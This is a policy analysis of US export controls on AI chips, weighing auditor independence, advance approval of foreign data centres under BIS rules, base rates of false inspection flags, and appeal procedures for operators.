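Of the three sets of terms for AI developers, only this one covers hardware. Under it, auditors should examine a company's computing hardware, digital systems and governance, and they could see how the company allocates its computing power. That could help to check a registered training run. But the auditors would be assessing the developer's safety and security, so they wouldn't trace chips that a reseller had sent to another country.

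| Arrangement | Status | Covers hardware? | Who selects and pays | Protection for repeat business | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS laboratory test | In force | Yes, chips before export to China | Exporter | None | None required; BIS checks exporters' statements by methods it chooses |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | No | Developer | None, but the fee can't depend on the result | None; officials can read the redacted report |
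| White House accord | Voluntary | No | Company | None | None beyond the company's board |
| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Partly, at AI developers | Left open | Standard terms to prevent shopping for auditors | Oversight by an "auditor of auditors" |

### Comparing the remedies

The cheapest remedies mostly remove the cruder kinds of bias. A ban on fees that depend on the result is easy to write, but the client can still reward a lenient auditor with more work. Assigning auditors at random and rechecking their work address that incentive, but cost more to run.

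| Remedy | Cost | Bias it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial stakes and result-based fees | Almost nothing | Part of the payment bias | The client can still choose and replace the auditor |
| Disclosure and waiting periods between jobs | Low, but it becomes harder to recruit specialists | Hidden ties, and hopes of a job with the client | Dependence on fees |
| Every result goes straight to the regulator | Almost nothing | Searching for another auditor after a failed test | Choosing a lenient auditor to begin with |
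| Compulsory rotation | Moderate: each new auditor has to learn the client's systems | Long dependence on one client | Reputation for leniency, as in Gujarat |
| Random assignment | Low, if there are enough qualified auditors | Selection, and repeat business with the client | Bribes and careless work |
| Flat fee from a common pool | The full price of a proper audit | Payment, including fees too low for the work | An auditor that takes the fee and skips the work |
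| Random rechecks | About 20% more testing at Gujarat's rate | Lack of checks | The rechecker must be independent too |
| Pay for accuracy | Nothing extra on average | Rewards for skipping the work | Usable only where someone can measure accuracy |
| "Auditor of auditors" | A permanent organisation | Lack of checks on auditors as a whole | Influence from the industry it oversees |

For chip exports, the cost of paying for tests from a common pool should not be a serious obstacle. Suppose exporters send 100 shipments a year to China and a thorough test costs $100,000. The pool would need $10 million a year for the tests and $2 million to repeat a fifth of them. A single shipment of 10,000 chips would be worth $310 million even at the price of the older H100, about $31,000 per chip, and the 25% tariff on it would bring in more than $77 million.

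Finding enough laboratories could be harder. If only two qualify, random assignment would still prevent the exporter from choosing between them, but BIS might hesitate to disqualify one and leave the other with a monopoly. BIS would also have to ask each laboratory's only competitor to recheck its work, and the competitor would gain from finding fault. Gujarat avoided this by giving the rechecks to colleges that could not take over the audits. A government or university laboratory could do the rechecks for chips.

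BIS could begin by requiring laboratories to report every test result directly to it and by having a random fifth of shipments retested. These two changes would address the worst weaknesses of the current rule and show BIS how often laboratories disagree. BIS could start assigning laboratories at random once enough had qualified. It issued the January rule without first inviting public comment, so it could probably make at least the reporting change quickly. A compulsory common fund would be more likely to need a new law.

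Random assignment is harder for audits of an AI developer than for chip tests. An H200 is the same in any laboratory, but an auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and the developer has good reason to worry about who sees its secrets. The regulator could still draw one auditor at random from a list of approved firms, but appoint it for a fixed term of perhaps three years and let the developer reject one name for a stated security reason. The developer would keep a little influence over the choice but couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. A second firm could repeat a few checks, ideally ones with clear numerical answers, such as how many chips were in the building or how many operations a training run used.

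## Granting, refusing and withdrawing the certificate

An auditor can report that 40 chips are missing or that a new customer has a Chinese parent company, but the authority has to decide what to do about it. It may approve the site, refuse it or approve it on conditions, and it may have to reconsider when the facts change. The United States has two models for data centres. One approved them in advance to receive controlled chips. The other, in the November 2026 BIS rule, can require a new licence when a data centre's customers change.

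### Approving a data centre in advance

In 2007 BIS created a list of trusted foreign companies, called validated end-users, whose suppliers could ship them agreed goods without applying for individual licences. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened the programme to data centres in October 2024.

According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), officials would consider an applicant's record on export rules, its business relationships and whether it agreed to on-site checks by American officials. The applicant's government would also have to give assurances to the US government, so a company with a perfect record could be refused because of its government. A successful applicant would get a letter listing the goods it could receive and any conditions.

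A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, joined by other agencies where appropriate, made the decision. Under the committee's procedures, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, approving a company took a unanimous vote, but removing one took only a majority. If the four departments split two against two, a new applicant would therefore be rejected, while a listed company would keep its place.

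Requiring all four departments to agree screens out most bad applicants but also blocks more good ones. Suppose each department independently accepts a bad applicant 30% of the time and rejects a good one 5% of the time. All four would accept a bad applicant less than 1% of the time, but at least one would reject a good applicant about 19% of the time. In practice the departments share information, so their mistakes would often coincide.

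The committee had 30 days to decide once all its members had the complete application. Time it spent waiting for more information did not count, so a decision could take much longer.

The programme for data centres has probably ended. Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, that the November rule removed the programme's framework from the regulations. If that is right, approved data centres no longer have to count their chips twice a year. But in its summary of the rule, BIS mentions only the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which came a few months after the programme, so part of the programme's original version may have survived.

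### Which failures should bar approval

The programme's last set of conditions is still a useful model, but it is weak evidence of how approval worked in practice because it dates from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the text as it stood in August 2026.

Some conditions were absolute. An approved company could have no ties to certain foreign military or intelligence bodies, and no owner in Macau or an arms-embargoed country could control or influence it. A new company could offer a credible plan for physical, cyber and personnel security in place of a track record. Companies had to report smaller Chinese investments, but these did not automatically disqualify them.

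Other conditions had little to do with diversion. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. These rules make sense as protection for valuable models against theft, but a site could meet them all and still rent its chips to a forbidden customer.

An authority should refuse approval if the applicant can't correct a failure or if the failure makes the rest of the evidence unreliable. If the applicant can correct the failure and inspectors can check the correction, a conditional certificate is usually better. The table applies this to some likely findings. It is a suggestion, not existing law.

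| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The applicant hid a forbidden owner | Refuse |
| The applicant knowingly gave false serial numbers or kept inspectors out | Refuse, and inspect its other sites |
| Chips are missing without explanation | Stop further deliveries until inspectors have matched the serial numbers |
| The applicant doesn't yet screen its cloud customers properly | Approve the chips for its own work, but not for rental |
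| Some chips are too old for attestation | Approve, with more frequent visits |
| A routine document is late | Approve, with a deadline |

A condition also needs a date and a consequence, as in "Screen every existing customer by 30 June, or receive no more chips." The operator then knows in advance what it must do and what will happen if it doesn't. A condition such as "Improve customer screening" is almost impossible to enforce because it has neither.

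The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China already attaches conditions to those sales. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that exporters must make the final recipients screen their own customers, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The weakness is that the exporter promises BIS this screening but relies on the recipient to do it.

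### How long approval should last

The committee's procedures set no expiry date, so a company stayed on the list until the committee removed it, which could happen suddenly. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), which BIS published on 2 September, removed Intel, Samsung and SK hynix chip factories in China from the list with effect from 31 December, 120 days later. BIS did not explain why it had chosen these factories.

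BIS expected the removals to lead to another 1,000 licence applications a year and 495 hours of paperwork, or about half an hour per application. This is trivial for companies of this size, but not knowing whether BIS will approve the next shipment is much more serious for a factory that needs regular deliveries. Samsung and SK hynix later received annual licences, according to the data-centre company Introl's blog post *BIS Export Policy Shift*, so they at least know when the next decision is due.

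Short terms keep the evidence current but take more of officials' time. If a renewal takes one officer a week, 1,000 sites with one-year certificates would occupy about 20 officers full-time, and BIS had only six officers for most of Asia. A two-year certificate would halve the work and seems a reasonable compromise if important changes end it early.

A certificate should end when the cluster changes owners, because the background checks covered the previous owner. It should also end when the cluster moves to another country. Replacing a few broken chips should only require an entry in the registry. For companies approved to operate in several countries, the January 2025 conditions required 60 days' notice before moving chips across a border, which gave BIS time to object. Any approved company also had to tell BIS if it stopped meeting a requirement. That duty is worth having, even though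 companies likely to break the rules are unlikely to report themselves.

### When a data centre's customers change

Under the November 2026 rule, a change of customers is a reason for a new decision even if no chip moves. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 500 H100s to a company headquartered in China. At about 15,800 units of TPP each, the chips provide 7.9 million units, below the rule's threshold of 12 million. If the customer rents another 300, the total rises to 12.6 million, and the operator needs a licence. Splitting the chips between two buildings may not avoid this requirement, because Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds together data centres that work as a linked whole.

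This is a big change for operators. BIS decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule applies to operators through the chips, by counting certain changes in how the chips are used as a transfer, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

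Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, a period that ends on 17 February 2027 by Gayed's calculation. An application still pending at BIS on that date would not be enough. BIS will decide each case on its merits. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, which leaves BIS only 29 days to correct any problems before the deadline. Operators therefore have to apply under wording that may still change.

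An operator that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions". These would hurt a company that planned to buy more chips but might not worry one that already had all it needed. BIS could make the penalty clearer by stating which exports it would stop and for how long.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same accelerators can recommend videos one week and train a language model the next. To rely on the exemption safely, BIS would need evidence of what the chips were doing, which is much harder to get than a customer's name.

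Operators had already spent months unsure of their legal position. In May 2026, BIS guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to continue using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, pointed out that the guidance did not define "bona fide operators". A temporary permission should state whom it covers and when it ends, so that operators can plan.

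### Why a flag should start an inspection

An authority with many approved sites will rely on cheap checks, such as timed signals or comparisons of sales records, to decide which sites need attention. Even a good check will mostly flag honest operators if few operators are dishonest. If 20 of 1,000 sites are diverting chips, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 18 diverting sites and 49 honest ones.

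| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting chips | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged site is diverting chips is:

18 / (18 + 49) = 27%

Automatic penalties would therefore punish 49 honest operators along with 18 smugglers. Only 27% of the flagged sites belong to smugglers, even though the check correctly classifies 90% of the dishonest sites and 95% of the honest ones. There are 49 times as many honest sites, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than the smugglers do.

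The flags are still useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Visiting the 67 flagged sites would reach 18 of the 20 smugglers, while visiting 67 at random would reach one or two. If a visit costs $20,000, inspecting the flagged sites costs $1.34 million, compared with $20 million for all 1,000. Inspectors should also visit some unflagged sites, because two smugglers passed the check and more may learn how to.

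Repeating the check makes a false alarm more likely. If a check with a 5% false alarm rate runs every month and its errors are independent, an honest site has a 46% chance of being flagged at least once in a year (1 − 0.95^12). A rule that withdrew the certificate after one failed check would eventually shut down almost every site, including honest ones.

Requiring two failures in a row would cut the number of honest sites flagged from 49 to two or three and still catch about 16 smugglers. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a site with a faulty network connection may fail every time. It is better to follow a failed signal check with a different kind of evidence, such as a visit on which inspectors switch the servers on.

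The share of sites diverting chips also matters. If 200 of the 1,000 sites were doing so, the same check would produce 180 correct flags and 40 false ones, so 82% of flagged sites would be guilty. An authority can reasonably act faster on a flag from a group of sites with a bad record, though about one flag in five would still be wrong.

Some actions are mild enough to take before the inspection. Each correct flag comes with about 2.7 false ones, so acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a smuggler is more than 2.7 times the harm to an honest operator. Holding the next delivery for a week would probably meet that condition, but switching off a working cluster probably would not without other evidence. If the Chip Security Act became law, the reports of failed checks it proposes would need the same caution.

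### How an operator could appeal

Refusing a new applicant is usually less harmful than closing a site that is already working. Under the programme for approving recipients in advance, a refused company lost a faster route but took on no new licence duty, and BIS could still approve its licences in the ordinary way. Refusal would matter more if a cluster needed the certificate to operate, because the whole building could sit idle.

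The approval committee's procedures let government agencies appeal a decision to a higher committee but gave applicants no equivalent right. The 2025 removals show why this matters, since a company that doesn't know the reason for a decision can't correct a mistake in it or fix the underlying problem.

A fair procedure for a flagged site could work as follows:

1. The authority tells the operator which check failed and gives it two weeks to explain. If it suspects smuggling, it sends inspectors first, because a warning would give the operator time to bring in dummy servers.
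2. Inspectors visit and record what they find. The operator can ask a second laboratory or inspection team to repeat a disputed test.
3. The authority decides within a fixed time and gives written reasons. It can suspend part of the certificate, such as permission to receive more chips, without closing the site.
4. The operator can appeal to officials who did not make the original decision. They should be able to see secret evidence even if the operator can't.

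Whether the site may keep working during the appeal should depend on the risk. If inspectors find 30 of 10,000 chips missing, running the other 9,970 during the appeal would do little harm. If they find thousands of dummy servers, waiting for the appeal to finish would only give the operator time to move the remaining real servers.

### Approval before use, or penalties afterwards

An authority could let operators start clusters without prior approval, check them later and punish violations. This works best when the operator has assets and staff within reach of a court, as an American AI developer does. Prior approval makes more sense for exports to risky destinations, because a fine doesn't bring back chips that have reached China, and a shell company may have no money to pay it. The objections to prior approval are serious, but better rules could reduce most of them.

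**Delay and idle hardware.** A cluster of 10,000 H100s costs about $310 million. If the chips are useful for four years, each idle day wastes about $212,000, and a month wastes $6.4 million. If an authority held up 1,000 clusters of this size for a month and stopped 18 smugglers as a result, the delay would cost about $350 million per smuggler, more than the price of the chips at one site. A two-day delay would cost about $24 million per smuggler.

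The price of the chips does not measure the harm they could do in a foreign army's hands, so even a $350 million cost might sometimes be justified. But officials can avoid most of that cost by checking the owner and customers during construction and inspecting the servers while engineers are testing them. The rules could also require the authority to grant a provisional certificate if it misses its own deadline, at least for low-risk sites. BIS expected 1,000 extra applications after the 2025 removals, which suggests that advance approval can even save time for a regular buyer.

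**Barriers to small firms.** Guards, security audits and compliance staff cost almost as much for a small site as for a large one. If they cost $2 million a year, an operator with 100,000 chips pays $20 per chip, while one with 1,000 chips pays $2,000 per chip. A size threshold helps by exempting small operators, as the November rule does for the smallest cloud companies with its remote-access threshold of roughly $24 million worth of H100s.

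The rule's separate licence requirement for chips sent to Singapore and four other countries is harder on local firms. It exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the transactions monthly (the first reporting cycle starts on 1 December, according to Gayed). An American cloud company can therefore get chips for a data centre in Singapore without the licence that its Singaporean competitor needs. There is a security argument for the exemption, since American companies are easier to investigate, but it also gives them a commercial advantage unrelated to how well they guard their chips.

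A government could refuse a certificate to put pressure on another country or to help a favoured company. The November rule shows how close these decisions are to politics. According to BIS's own press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

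Political direction can be legitimate, because export controls are part of foreign policy. But an operator may be unable to tell whether it was refused because of its own conduct or because of a quarrel between governments. Published criteria and written reasons would make misuse easier to spot. Relying on later penalties would not remove the problem, since governments can also choose whom to punish for political reasons. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion already face the threat of import restrictions and tighter controls on chips.

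**Foreign buyers turning elsewhere.** Singapore's government is studying the US rule, and Garekar (2026) warns in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that it could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the government says it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws.

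For now, most buyers have few good alternatives to Nvidia and AMD, so they are more likely to accept the licences, build in another country or rent from an American cloud company than to give up American chips. That could change over several years as other suppliers improve. Gayed argues that the AI Diffusion Rule had already driven allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. Quick decisions would help to keep these customers, as would opening the exemption to any foreign company that accepted the same reporting and inspections as an approved American one.
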